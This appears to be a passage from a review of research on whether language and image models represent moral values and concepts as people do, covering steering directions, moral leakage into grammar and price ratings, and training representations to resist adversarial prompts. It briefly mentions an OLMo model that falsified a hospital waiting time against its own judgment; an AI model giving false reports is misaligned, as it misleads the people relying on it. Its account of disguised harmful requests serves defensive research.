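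The size of that common part depends heavily on the neutral texts. When Reblitz-Richardson compared the nonmoral concepts with one shared set of neutral sentences instead of a matched set for each, their average cosine rose from 0.013 to 0.53. A cosine of 0.26 therefore means little without a control built in the same way. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that even with the control, the common part might be emotional charge or general goodness and badness instead of morality.

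### Do they form the groups the theory predicts?

Here Reblitz-Richardson found no evidence for the theory. The cosines at one middle layer of the smallest model show why:

| | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Fairness | | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Liberty | | | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Loyalty | | | | 0.33 | 0.24 |
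| Authority | | | | | 0.30 |

Pairs within the same group, such as care and fairness or loyalty and authority, average 0.265, while pairs from different groups average 0.260. The theory predicts a clear gap between these averages, but they are almost equal.

However, the test could not have given statistically significant support for the theory's split, because there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three. The theory's split would fit best by chance one time in ten, which is more often than the usual 5% threshold allows. Still, it ranked no higher than fourth at any layer of this model.

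Yu and colleagues did not find the two groups either when they measured the distances between foundations. Their summary, that models distinguish the foundations in a way that "aligns with human judgments", refers to the labeled posts, not to these distances. In all 14 models, loyalty and authority were close together. In 12, fairness was closer to authority than to care, and in 12, sanctity stood apart from the rest. The table above has similar features, although the differences are small and come from a single layer. Loyalty and authority are the most similar pair, fairness is closer to authority than to care, and care and sanctity have the lowest average similarity to the others.

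So most of the apparent conflict comes from what each team compared with people. Instruction tuning can't explain it, because the two groups were also missing from Yu and colleagues' base models. Stimuli and measures may explain smaller differences, such as why Reblitz-Richardson found that care and sanctity often clustered together, whereas Yu and colleagues found them isolated. Reblitz-Richardson compared directions derived from short, matched sentences, while Yu and colleagues measured how well directions separated Reddit posts, which vary far more in subject and style.

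Other work does report the predicted structure. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tested a revised version of the theory, which divides fairness into equality and proportionality, meaning that people get what they deserve. It grouped equality with care, and proportionality with loyalty, authority and purity. In two base models, the cosines between steering directions were 0.04 to 0.10 higher within these groups than between them, for the four methods that derive directions from the model's activations. Dividing fairness may explain the different result. If texts about fairness are often about cheating and what people deserve, an undivided fairness category would end up near authority, as it did in the other two studies. But there are only 15 ways to split six concepts into a group of two and a group of four, so this test is also weak.

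Language may matter as well. *The Straight and Narrow* (2026) reports that models' moral representations in English and Chinese are "shared yet different".

### Comparing models with brains

Karami, Zandi and Hatami (2025), in *Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models*, used brain responses as a different human reference. They compared these with several mid-sized models using RSA and also report a structure consistent with Moral Foundations Theory. The best match was between the models' middle layers and the posterior cingulate cortex, a region toward the back of the brain's inner surface. These layers also predicted how wrong people judged actions to be.

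The brain plausibly has a structure for moral concepts that a language model could match. In *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation* (2023), each moral foundation produced its own pattern of activity across the cortex. People's political orientation affected these patterns, so how well a model matches the brain could depend on the politics of the people scanned.

However, a match with brain data is weak evidence that models and people judge in the same way. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) re-examined such claims for Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Several general-purpose models without this training produced activity patterns that correlated with human brain scans at over 0.9. The networks described earlier that relied on a single pixel also matched brain data well. Moral scenarios could have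 similar confounds, since those about sanctity may be more disgusting than those about fairness.

### When moral content leaks into other judgments

People can recognize that a sentence is grammatical even if it describes something terrible. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether language models also keep different kinds of goodness, such as grammatical and moral goodness, separate. Their results also bear on what the moral foundations have in common, because if they share a general sense of good and bad, it would affect nonmoral judgments too.

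They started with 17 actions, ranging from donating a kidney to a stranger to selling counterfeit cancer drugs. They wrote each in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, for a total of 68 sentences. About 41 people rated each sentence for morality, and a separate group rated it for grammar, both on a scale from −10 to 10. The two sets of ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.05). A second set of 68 sentences used the same actions but added an irrelevant object at four price levels. In the kidney sentences, for example, the speaker notices a nurse's watch, which might be a $25 Casio or a $7,500 Omega.

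The models then rated the same sentences. If they distinguished the kinds of value, their grammar and price ratings would be unrelated to people's moral judgments of the action.

| Model | Grammar rating and human morality rating | Grammar rating and human grammar rating | Price rating and human morality rating | Price rating and actual price (log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
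| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.78 |

Qwen2.5 7B scored the grammar of two correctly written sentences very differently, giving −3.77 to one about abandoning children at a rest stop and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water. Moral judgments leaked into grammar ratings to some degree in most of the open models, but not in the closed ones, such as GPT-5.4 nano. Leakage into price ratings occurred in both open and closed models. It was unrelated to the number of parameters but tended to be similar within a model family.

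Grammar and price barely affected the models' moral ratings, which correlated with people's at 0.91 or higher. So these models accurately predict how people judge such actions, at least when the actions are this clear-cut. The problem is that morality also affects the models' ratings of grammar and price, where it isn't relevant.

The grammar result is stronger than the price result because people rated the same sentences as the models. The models' economic ratings were compared with retail prices, not with people's estimates, and people might also undervalue a clock displayed next to counterfeit medicine. The models also rated whole sentences, so some may have counted the value of the action as well as the object.

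Cho and colleagues next derived a moral direction in the open models by subtracting the average activations for 48 bad actions from those for 48 good ones. They derived directions for grammar and price in a similar way, then scored every test sentence on each direction. In Qwen2.5 7B, the moral and grammatical scores correlated at up to 0.75. The moral and price scores correlated at 0.37 in an early layer but at −0.80 in a middle one, where morally good sentences scored as cheaper. This reversal is hard to reconcile with a simple overlap between the two kinds of value, since the model's answers showed the opposite pattern. The correlations appeared in both base and tuned models, so training on human feedback can't be the only cause.

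To test whether the moral direction caused the leakage, the team intervened on it. If *v* is the direction, scaled to length 1, the usual way to remove it from an activation *x* is

$$x'=x-(v\cdot x)\,v$$

This had no reliable effect on moral ratings, so they subtracted twice as much:

$$x'=x-2(v\cdot x)\,v$$

The intervention reverses an activation's score on the moral direction, so a score of 3 becomes −3 instead of 0. Applying it at the most effective layer raised the correlation between Qwen2.5 7B's price ratings and actual prices from 0.20 to 0.55. The model's grammar ratings also improved, while its ratings of unrelated qualities, such as the size of animals, did not change. The moral direction therefore affects the model's judgments of price and grammar. But because the intervention reverses moral information instead of deleting it, it doesn't show how the model would judge grammar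 without any moral information.

This kind of leakage could lead a model to undervalue a stolen watch for an insurance claim because theft is wrong. Cho and colleagues also worry about choices that require weighing a moral wrong against an economic benefit, but they did not test any such decisions. Suppressing a model's moral judgment would be a bad way to fix this problem.

### Schwartz's circle in steering directions

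Abootorabi and colleagues asked whether the directions that steer a model toward different values form Schwartz's circle. They used a version with 20 values, which places neighbors 18 degrees apart. For two values *k* steps apart, the theoretical similarity is

$$T=\cos(18^\circ\times k)$$

Achievement and dominance are neighbors on the circle, so their similarity is 0.95. Achievement and societal security are a quarter of the circle apart, which gives 0, and achievement and dependability are opposites, which gives −1. The team then correlated these similarities with the cosines between the model's steering directions over all 190 pairs, which is RSA with a theory in place of the human data.

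Each direction came from 200 questions, each with one answer that expressed the value and one that was neutral. The team compared seven ways of turning these into a direction. Four derive it from differences between the activations for the two kinds of answer. The other three look for a direction that produces the desired answers, however it does so. Here are two of each kind for Qwen3.5-9B, with the correlation between activations before any steering as a baseline:

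| Method | Correlation with the circle, base model | Correlation with the circle, tuned model | Gain in choosing the target value, base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.22 | 0.13 | – |
| SAS (from activations) | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 points |
| CAA (from activations) | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 points |
| OPT (from answers) | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 points |
| BiPO (from answers) | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 points |

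All four methods made the model choose answers expressing the target value about equally often, but only SAS and CAA produced directions that resembled the circle. A method can therefore make a model express a value without capturing how that value relates to others. The comparison is less clear on a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, because SAS and CAA also steered it far better than OPT and BiPO did.

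*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) provides independent support for the circle. For each of ten Schwartz values, it isolated the direction shared by a model's default expression of the value and its expression on request. Two dimensions captured 72.5% of the variation among the ten directions, compared with about 22% if they had been unrelated, and the directions clustered much as the theory predicts.

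A correlation of 0.51 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Some of the agreement may also come from the texts, because most of the examples in *Steering Geometry* were arguments that people had labeled with one or more values, and neighboring values can share an argument. When Abootorabi and colleagues favored arguments with a single label, the correlations fell but remained significant. The *p*-values, some below 10<sup>−13</sup>, are also too small if the test treated the 190 pairs as independent, since they come from only 20 directions. Shuffling the value labels, as described earlier, would be a better test.

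Larger models usually matched the theory better than smaller ones in the same family, but more capable models did not always match it better. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.38 with CAA, below the 0.41 of the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. Instruction tuning weakened the match for Qwen3.5-9B, the only model the team tested both with and without it. This may not hold for other families. Yu and colleagues found that tuning made all five moral foundations less distinct in Qwen2.5-7B but made care much more distinct in the smaller Llama model.

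The most useful result for value alignment is that steering a model toward one value can have predictable side effects on others. Abootorabi and colleagues steered toward one value and measured how often the model chose answers expressing each of the other 19. With activation-based methods, the model tended to favor neighboring values more and opposing values less, while the other methods' side effects followed no clear pattern. A developer who strengthens one value could therefore use the circle to anticipate what else will change. But how closely a method's directions matched the circle predicted one measure of these side effects only slightly better than its raw steering success did, and the comparison rests on seven methods and two models. The models also only chose between two written answers, which is very different from acting on a value when doing so requires a sacrifice.

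### Giving people and models the same statements to rank

If a model endorses honesty, kindness and obedience in separate questions, its answers don't show which it ranks highest. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used a Q-sort, which forces a choice by having participants rank statements in columns of fixed size. The study's 140 moral statements went into nine columns, with room for only eight statements each in the top and bottom columns. Thirty-five people living in 22 countries provided the human rankings. Twelve models from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families ranked the same statements, ten times at each of two randomness settings. The study compares the structure of these answers and does not examine the models' activations.

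The people's rankings fell into three broad viewpoints, which the team named "Empathic Protection", "Civic Decency" and "Liberty & Accountability". The team used each statement's position in the three viewpoints as its coordinates. For each model, the coordinates were the three main patterns of variation across its ten rankings. The team then used RSA to compare the distances between statements for people with those for each model.

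Agreement with the human structure was very low. The highest correlation was 0.176, for DeepSeek-V3, and several were slightly negative. A second measure, which first rotates one set of coordinates to fit the other, reached 0.372 for GPT-5.1. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave almost identical rankings each time, had a correlation of −0.033 with the human structure.

These numbers probably understate how much the models' priorities resemble people's. The human coordinates describe what different groups of people put first, while a model's coordinates depend on how its rankings vary from one run to the next. A model that reproduced a human viewpoint perfectly in every run would get no score, because its rankings wouldn't vary. Two Qwen models got no score because they gave the same ranking in every run.

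Zheng and colleagues also made a simpler comparison, between each model's average ranking and the human viewpoint closest to it. The median correlation was 0.143 and the highest was 0.332, so the models' rankings still looked quite unlike people's. But when the team reworded the instructions for GPT-5.1, its average rankings under the two wordings correlated at only 0.10 at one setting and 0.30 at the other. If a model's priorities change that much with the phrasing, its low correlation with people may reflect unstable answers more than any settled difference in values.

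Even if a model ranked values consistently, its ranking would not show how it behaves, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. The OLMo model that often falsified the hospital waiting time, against its own judgment, could put honesty in the top column of a Q-sort and still falsify the time.

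## Does training a model to represent things as people do make it behave better?

Instead of only measuring a model's moral concepts, a developer could train the model to represent things more as people do, then test whether it behaves better. Researchers first did this with image models, where training on human similarity judgments usually improved learning from a single example and recognition of difficult photographs. The main evidence on moral behavior is an experiment from September 2026, in which training language models' representations on human moral judgments made the models harder to trick, but training their answers on the same judgments had the opposite effect.

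### Fitting a network to odd-one-out choices

Image models tend to get fine distinctions right and broad ones wrong. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) reports that the models capture how similar people find two breeds of dog, but represent the relation between dogs and fish much less systematically. One standard classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because the pictures had similar textures, colors or backgrounds. A classifier that only has to tell lizards apart from everything else gains little by placing them near other animals.

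The study appeared in *Nature* in November 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) presented it as a step toward more intuitive and trustworthy AI. It uses the odd-one-out choices that Hebart and colleagues collected. The first step mostly follows a method that Muttenthaler and other colleagues published in 2023, which leaves the network alone and learns a transformation of its activations. If *x* is the list of numbers for one image, the new list is

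$$x'=Wx+b$$

where *W* is a square matrix of adjustable numbers and *b* a list of adjustable constants. The similarity *S′* of two images is the inner product of their new lists.

Suppose a person sees a lizard, a dog and a fern, and picks the fern as the odd one out. The model's probability of making the same choice, which leaves the lizard and dog as the most similar pair, is

$$q_{\text{lizard,dog}}=\frac{e^{S'_{\text{lizard,dog}}}}{e^{S'_{\text{lizard,dog}}}+e^{S'_{\text{lizard,fern}}}+e^{S'_{\text{dog,fern}}}}$$

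If the similarities were, for example, 2 for lizard and fern, 1 for lizard and dog, and 0 for dog and fern, the model would give the person's choice a probability of only 24%. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to reduce the average of −ln *q* over all the choices people made. If training swapped the first two similarities, the probability would rise to 67% and −ln *q* would fall from 1.41 to 0.41.

This could ruin the fine distinctions that the network already makes. Imagine a network with two units, of which the second separates breeds of dog. Breeds hardly matter when the choice is between a dog, a lizard and a fern, so the best-fitting *W* might erase that unit. The method therefore adds a penalty:

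$$\lambda\,\lVert W-\bar w I\rVert_F^2$$

Here *w̄* is the average of the numbers on the diagonal of *W*, and *I* is the matrix that changes nothing. Stretching every unit equally adds no penalty, because each image keeps the same neighbors. Multiplying the two units by 1.2 and 0.8 adds a penalty of 0.08λ, while multiplying them by 2 and 0, which erases the differences between breeds, adds 2λ. A larger λ keeps more of the local structure but worsens the fit to people's choices.

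The later paper made one important change to the fitting. People often disagree about the odd one out, so it replaced the single correct answer with the probability that people would give each answer, estimated by a statistical model. Suppose 70% of people would pick the fern, 20% the dog and 10% the lizard. With *p* for these human probabilities, the quantity to reduce is now

$$\sum p\,\ln\frac{p}{q}$$

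This comes to 0.51 for the original similarities in the example and 0.006 for the swapped ones. A model that gave the fern a 99% probability and split the rest evenly would get 0.79. That is a worse score than that of the model that favored the wrong answer, because the 99% probability doesn't reflect how much people disagree.

### Using the fitted model as a teacher

The human data include only one image for each of 1,854 objects, which is very little for retraining a large network. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore used their fitted version of SigLIP, a large image model, to generate as many simulated human judgments as they needed. This teacher model matched people's choices 61.7% of the time on data held out of its training, against a noise ceiling of 66.7%.

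They ran photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for training classifiers, through the teacher and grouped them into broad clusters. Then they drew triplets, always with two images from one cluster and the third from another, and recorded the teacher's probability for each possible answer. Finally, they fine-tuned other networks, the "students", until their own probabilities matched the teacher's. A second penalty,

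$$\lambda\,\lVert\theta^*-\theta\rVert_2^2$$

kept each student's parameters θ close to their values θ<sup>*</sup> before fine-tuning, again to preserve what it had already learned. Unlike the first step, this changes the network itself.

The students are never trained on human answers, so they can also learn the teacher's mistakes. One image in each triplet comes from a different cluster, so the training concentrates on broad categories, where the models were weakest.

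### What improved in the image models

To test the result at several levels, the team collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Kind of choice | Models before training | Models after training | One person against the majority of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |

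On broad categories, the trained models matched the majority answer more often than individual people did. This is possible because a model can learn the typical answer, while any one person has some unusual opinions. Training also made the models' uncertainty more like people's. For broad categories, the triplets that a trained model found most ambiguous tended to be the ones that people answered slowly, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.51, compared with at most 0.18 before training. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model trained on both text and images, did about as well as the better image models that had not had this training, so extensive language training had not made it match people as well as the trained models did.

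These results show that the models learned what the team trained them on. To test whether they had also become more useful, Muttenthaler and colleagues gave each model one labeled example of each category in a dataset and had it classify the rest. Accuracy rose in 32 of the 40 combinations of four models and ten datasets. The largest gain they mention was on a dataset of pets, where one model became 2.7 times as accurate as before.

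Each model also did better when the test images came from different subgroups than the training images, as when a classifier trained on some breeds of dog has to recognize others. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points, a gain comparable to those from methods designed specifically to improve robustness.

The students had also learned from a large, capable teacher, which might have helped them even if the teacher had never learned from human judgments. The team asked people to judge cases where an aligned model disagreed with one that lacked the human alignment, and every participant agreed more often with the aligned model. So the human data made the representations more human-like, but that comparison does not show how much of the improvement on pets or ImageNet-A came from the human data.

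### Could medium alignment be the worst?

A partly successful attempt at alignment might make a model worse. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, compared 491 image models with the similarity judgments that Peterson and colleagues had collected. The most aligned models were the best at learning new categories from between 1 and 80 examples each, but the least aligned ones beat those in the middle. The same pattern appeared in accuracy on unusual images:

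| Test images | Five most aligned models | Five closest to average | Five least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that models tend to misclassify | 60% | 10% | 31% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 62% | 39% | 51% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48% | 27% | 38% |

Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted this U-shape from information theory. In their analysis, a teacher describes a new object to a learner only by answering questions such as "Is it closer to a horse than to a toaster?" If the teacher and learner represent things identically, each answer gives the learner one bit of information. The number of answers the learner needs then grows with *d* log *n*, where *n* is the number of familiar objects and *d* is the number of dimensions in the space that represents them.

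If their representations differ, some fraction ε of the teacher's answers will be wrong for the learner. This is like sending messages over a line that randomly turns some ones into zeros and vice versa. The information that gets through per answer is

$$C=1+\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

and the number of answers needed rises in proportion to 1/*C*.

| Answers that are wrong for the learner | Information per answer, in bits | Answers needed, relative to perfect alignment |
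|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

If someone answers yes-or-no questions wrong 90% of the time, a listener who knows to believe the opposite learns as much as they would from someone who is right 90% of the time. If the person is wrong half the time, the listener learns nothing from the answers.

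This theory probably does not explain the experimental result. It predicts the worst performance at 50% agreement, but the experiment tested whether models did better the further they were from average alignment. The two are equivalent only if the average model agrees with people no more often than chance. That seems unlikely for ordinary image classifiers, since VGG matched people's judgments of animals fairly well even before any fitting. The least aligned models would also have to disagree with people about similarity more often than they agree.

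Differences between model families are a simpler explanation for the U-shape. All the models in the BEiT family had very low alignment but learned well from few examples. Almost all the MobileNets, which are small, efficient networks, had low-to-medium alignment and learned poorly. A few families like these could produce a U-shape even if medium alignment does no harm.

The extremes in the table also make the relationship look stronger than it is. Across all 491 models, the correlations between accuracy on these images and distance from average alignment ranged from 0.11 to 0.24, so the strongest explains only about 6% of the variance. Alignment explained about 20% of the variance in learning from one example, but only on photographs similar to those used to measure alignment. It explained less for pictures of clothing and less still for handwritten digits.

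The U-shape may not apply to values. A learner can benefit from very low alignment only if it can relearn what its similarities mean. The kernel learners that Wynn and colleagues tested couldn't do this, because their similarities stayed fixed. Sucholutsky and Griffiths also warn that human representations may not help with problems such as protein folding, where the right answer doesn't depend on what people think. That warning applies less to values, because the machine's task there is to learn people's judgments.

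### Do language models blur moral categories?

Psychologists have long observed that people consider some members of a category more typical than others, as a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. According to prototype theory, people organize a concept around its central cases and classify new cases by how closely they resemble the central ones. Moral concepts may work the same way. Robbing a shop is a central case of theft, while keeping a borrowed pen is a marginal one.

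In *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* (March 2026), Li, Teng and Wang used this theory to examine 23 language models. As a human reference, they built about 251,000 "moral vectors" from Social-Chemistry-101, a dataset of judgments about everyday behavior. They found that the models did not distinguish opposed moral categories or reflect how typical an action was of its category. Neither larger size nor explicit alignment training removed the problem, which they called "moral indifference".

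This may be compatible with two other findings that seem to conflict with it, because a model can contain a moral distinction that hardly affects its overall similarities. One is that moral directions separated moral texts from neutral ones in almost every model studied. The other comes from *LLM Safety Alignment Is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, a theoretical paper about why safe and harmful prompts become separated inside models after ordinary alignment training.

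In this invented example, a text's activations have a part of length 3 that depends on its topic and wording, and a part of length 1 that depends on whether the action is good or bad. The moral part points in opposite directions for good and bad actions, and the topic parts are perpendicular for unrelated topics. The middle column gives the cosine similarities for this case, and the last column gives them after training raises the length of the moral part to 3.

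| Pair of actions | Weak moral part | Strong moral part |
|---|---|---|
| Paying your sister's rent; stealing your sister's rent | 0.8 | 0 |
| Paying your sister's rent; rescuing a dog | 0.1 | 0.5 |

With the weak moral part, the kind act is far closer to the theft than to another kind act. Even so, a linear probe could separate good actions from bad ones perfectly, because it can use only the moral part. Lampinen and colleagues' networks likewise relied on a feature that was barely visible in their activations. "Indifference" may therefore be too strong a word for what Li and colleagues found. Morality may just make up a much smaller part of the models' representations than people's judgments would suggest.

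A difference in scope could explain the rest of the conflict. Developers train models to recognize requests they should refuse, and Reblitz-Richardson found that refusals used only a narrow part of a model's moral representation, the part concerned with harm. Training could separate those requests from safe ones and leave categories such as loyalty and betrayal as poorly separated as before.

### Training answers or representations on the same judgments

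In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (September 2026), Li, Teng and colleagues then tested whether correcting the categories makes models safer. They used 251,334 moral annotations to train models in two ways.

The first was standard behavioral training, which teaches a model to give the judgments that people gave. The second, called representational similarity optimization, changes the model's internal representations to reflect how people's judgments categorize actions, including how typical each action is. It does not supervise the model's answers. In the example above, this training would move the theft away from the kind act and bring the two kind acts closer together.

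| | Training the answers | Training the representations |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit moral judgments | Learned as intended | More modest gains |
| Internal moral categories | Largely unchanged | Reorganized |
| Resistance to adversarial prompts | Worse | Better |

An adversarial prompt disguises a harmful request so that a model fails to recognize it. Resistance to these prompts improved consistently across models of different sizes, several benchmarks and different kinds of attack.

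Both methods used the same annotations, so the difference can't be explained by one having more information about people's views. This is a better test than most studies of representational alignment, which compare models that differ in many other ways. The result also supports Oktar and colleagues' worry about training on human feedback, since the behaviorally trained models gave better answers while their categories stayed mostly the same.

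The example suggests how the method might work. Suppose a harmful request is worded like a harmless one, so that it shares its topic and wording with harmless texts but only its moral part with known harmful ones. If the moral part is weak, the request has a similarity of 0.8 to the harmless texts and 0.1 to the harmful ones, and a model that decides by overall similarity will probably comply. If the moral part is strong, the similarities are 0 and 0.5, and the model will probably refuse. But a model that used only the moral part would recognize the request as harmful in both cases. The explanation therefore works only if real models decide by overall similarity, and the improvement in robustness does not show that they do.

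It is also unclear why training the answers made models easier to trick. Judging whether an action is wrong is a different task from refusing to help with it, and learning to judge may have disrupted the models' existing safety training. If so, part of the gap between the methods comes from damage done by training the answers. That damage can't explain the whole result, because training the representations improved robustness beyond its original level.

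It is also possible that pushing good and bad actions apart would have made the models just as robust without any information about which actions are typical. Researchers could test this by shuffling the typicality scores within each category and repeating the training. If the models became just as robust, the improvement would be due to the broad moral split.

The March paper had already tried a more targeted intervention on one model, Qwen3-8B. Li and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations *h* from a large set of features:

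$$h\approx\sum_i f_i d_i$$

Each *d<sub>i</sub>* is the direction in activation space for one feature, and *f<sub>i</sub>* is the strength of that feature for a given text. Most strengths are zero for any one text, so researchers can often work out what a feature represents. The team chose features that each corresponded to one moral concept and rearranged the relations between them to match the human data.

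The resulting model won 75% of pairwise comparisons on Flames, an adversarial benchmark. A win rate doesn't measure how safe the answers were, since both answers in a pair could be safe or both harmful. The September study offers stronger evidence because it covers models of several sizes and compares the two kinds of training on the same data.

Behaving well requires a model both to resist disguised requests and to act on its own judgment under pressure. Neither moral judgments nor adversarial prompts test whether a model does the second, which the OLMo model in the hospital scenario often failed to do.

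### Robustness without human similarity data

Developers can also change a model's representations without collecting human similarity judgments. This is usually called representation engineering. Its simplest version is the steering described earlier, which moves the model's activations along a chosen direction every time the model runs.

*The Straight and Narrow* steers models with "moral vectors", computed from the difference between a model's average activations on virtuous and vicious texts. It adjusts the steering to each input, because constant steering toward safety can make a model less helpful.

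*Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) makes the change permanent by turning steering into a training objective. Its method, RepBend, reduced the success rate of attacks by up to 95% across several benchmarks, with negligible loss of general ability. A 95% reduction would take an attack from working 40 times in 100 to working twice. RepBend also outperformed earlier methods with the same aim.

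So large gains in robustness do not require human similarity judgments. Li and colleagues' method shows that human moral categories can help. But a developer who only wants a model to refuse harmful requests would need to know whether the method beats RepBend on the same models and attacks.

Similarity data might be more useful where a single direction contains too little information. A direction from unsafe to safe doesn't show whether cheating a taxi driver is more like theft or rudeness. A similarity matrix records how similar every pair of actions is, and Wynn and colleagues' learners depended on this information to judge actions they had never tried. Representation engineering could add more directions, one for each value, but the developer would still have to decide how the directions should relate to each other.

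### Predicting what else the training will change

Training a model on one value can change others in unwanted ways. Ibrahim and others, cited by Liu and colleagues, found that training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories or give bad advice. Liu and colleagues could partly predict such effects from a model's representations of the values, but not from written descriptions of them.

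When Liu and colleagues gave the same text-embedding model examples of responses for and against each value, its predictions improved substantially, though the language models' own activations still did better. The embedding model was therefore not the only reason the descriptions failed. The improvement also reduces the doubt about Wynn and colleagues' materials, because their learners compared descriptions of particular actions, which are closer to examples of behavior than to definitions of values.

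The predictions also held for both training methods that Liu and colleagues used. In the first, the model learned from 4,000 pairs of responses per value, with one response in each pair following the value more closely. In the second, it imitated about 5,000 model-written responses that followed the value. They also prepared their four base models for each kind of training and compared how the resulting models represented the 66 values. The similarity matrices correlated at 0.84 on average. Different models therefore organize these values in much the same way, whether or not people do, so measurements on a small model might help a developer choose values for a larger one.

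Developers usually train for many values at once. To study this, the team defined the coherence of a set of *n* values as the average similarity between their representations *E*:

$$\text{coherence}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(E_i,E_j)$$

The researchers picked 64 sets of six values that varied widely in coherence and trained a copy of Qwen3-8B on each. They then inserted a reply that went against the trained values into a conversation, as if the model had already given it, and checked whether the model returned to those values in its next reply.

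Models trained on more coherent sets were more likely to do so, with a correlation of 0.43. When the team computed coherence from written descriptions instead, the correlation was only 0.12 and not statistically significant. One plausible reason for the stronger correlation is that similar values reinforce each other during training, so each benefits from examples meant for the others. However, a coherent set of values isn't necessarily good, since six kinds of obedience would probably be very coherent. A developer who wants a model to be both honest and kind may have to accept a less coherent set, and could use the measure to see where extra training is needed.

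Liu and colleagues also used the representations to sort 266 values from real conversations with Claude into four groups: supportive relationships, rigorous work, the welfare of society, and professional and intellectual integrity. They then applied this scheme and two existing ones to the values used in training, and checked whether values in the same group had similar effects on a model. Each scheme's score is how many standard deviations better it did than random groups of the same sizes.

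| Basis for grouping the values | Score |
|---|---|
| A model's activations | 2.61 |
| Theories of human values | 1.62 |
| Written descriptions | 0.95 |

Human theories captured some of the pattern in the side effects of training, but the model's own organization of values captured more. To predict these effects, a developer should therefore look at how the model represents values, even if people would arrange them differently.

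Human-like representations could still be useful, because people could better anticipate the side effects of training by intuition if a model organized values as they do. Liu and colleagues measured the representations without first changing them, so they did not test this. A direct test would use a method like Li and colleagues' to separate a model's representations of two values, such as empathy and agreeing with whatever the user believes. If training for empathy then no longer made the model agree with users more, the representation would be a cause of the side effect as well as a way to predict it.

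## Can social bias be read from the distances between representations?

Li and colleagues trained models to give better moral answers, but the models largely kept their old moral categories. A model trained not to express stereotypes might still represent women as closer to family life and men as closer to science. Researchers use several methods to look for such associations in the distances between representations, and they often find ones that psychologists have also measured in people. It is much less clear whether these distances predict how a model will treat people.

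### From reaction times to distances

The best-known method copies a psychological test, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Greenwald and others introduced in *Measuring individual differences in implicit cognition* (1998). People taking the test sort words as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. They are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do. Psychologists take the difference in speed as a measure of how strongly people associate two ideas.

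Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, measured bias using distances between word representations instead of reaction times. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) works on word embeddings, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers. They used GloVe embeddings, which have 300 numbers per word and are derived from how often words appear near each other in 840 billion words of web text, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists.

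The test needs two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*, such as names common in two ethnic groups, and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B*, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Each target word *w* gets a score:

$$s(w)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The score is positive if the word is closer to the pleasant words. The effect size is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores:

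$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w)}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Emily and Greg score 0.10 and 0.06, while Lakisha and Jamal score −0.04 and −0.08. The group averages are 0.08 and −0.06, a difference of 0.14. Dividing that difference by the standard deviation of the four scores, 0.084, gives an effect size of about 1.67. Psychologists usually call an effect size above 0.8 large.

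To see whether chance could explain the result, the test regroups the names in every possible way. There are six ways to split four names into two groups of two, and only the original split produces a difference this big. The *p*-value is therefore one in six, or about 0.17, which is not significant despite the large effect. With eight names per group, there would be 12,870 splits, so a real test can reach much lower *p*-values.

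Caliskan and colleagues reproduced all eight IAT findings that they tried:

| Association | People tested | Effect size, people | Effect size, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 32 | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Instruments pleasant, weapons unpleasant | 32 | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American names pleasant, African American names unpleasant | 26 | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 39,000 | 0.72 | 1.81 |
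| Math with male terms, arts with female terms | 28,000 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science with male terms, arts with female terms | 91 | 1.47 | 1.24 |
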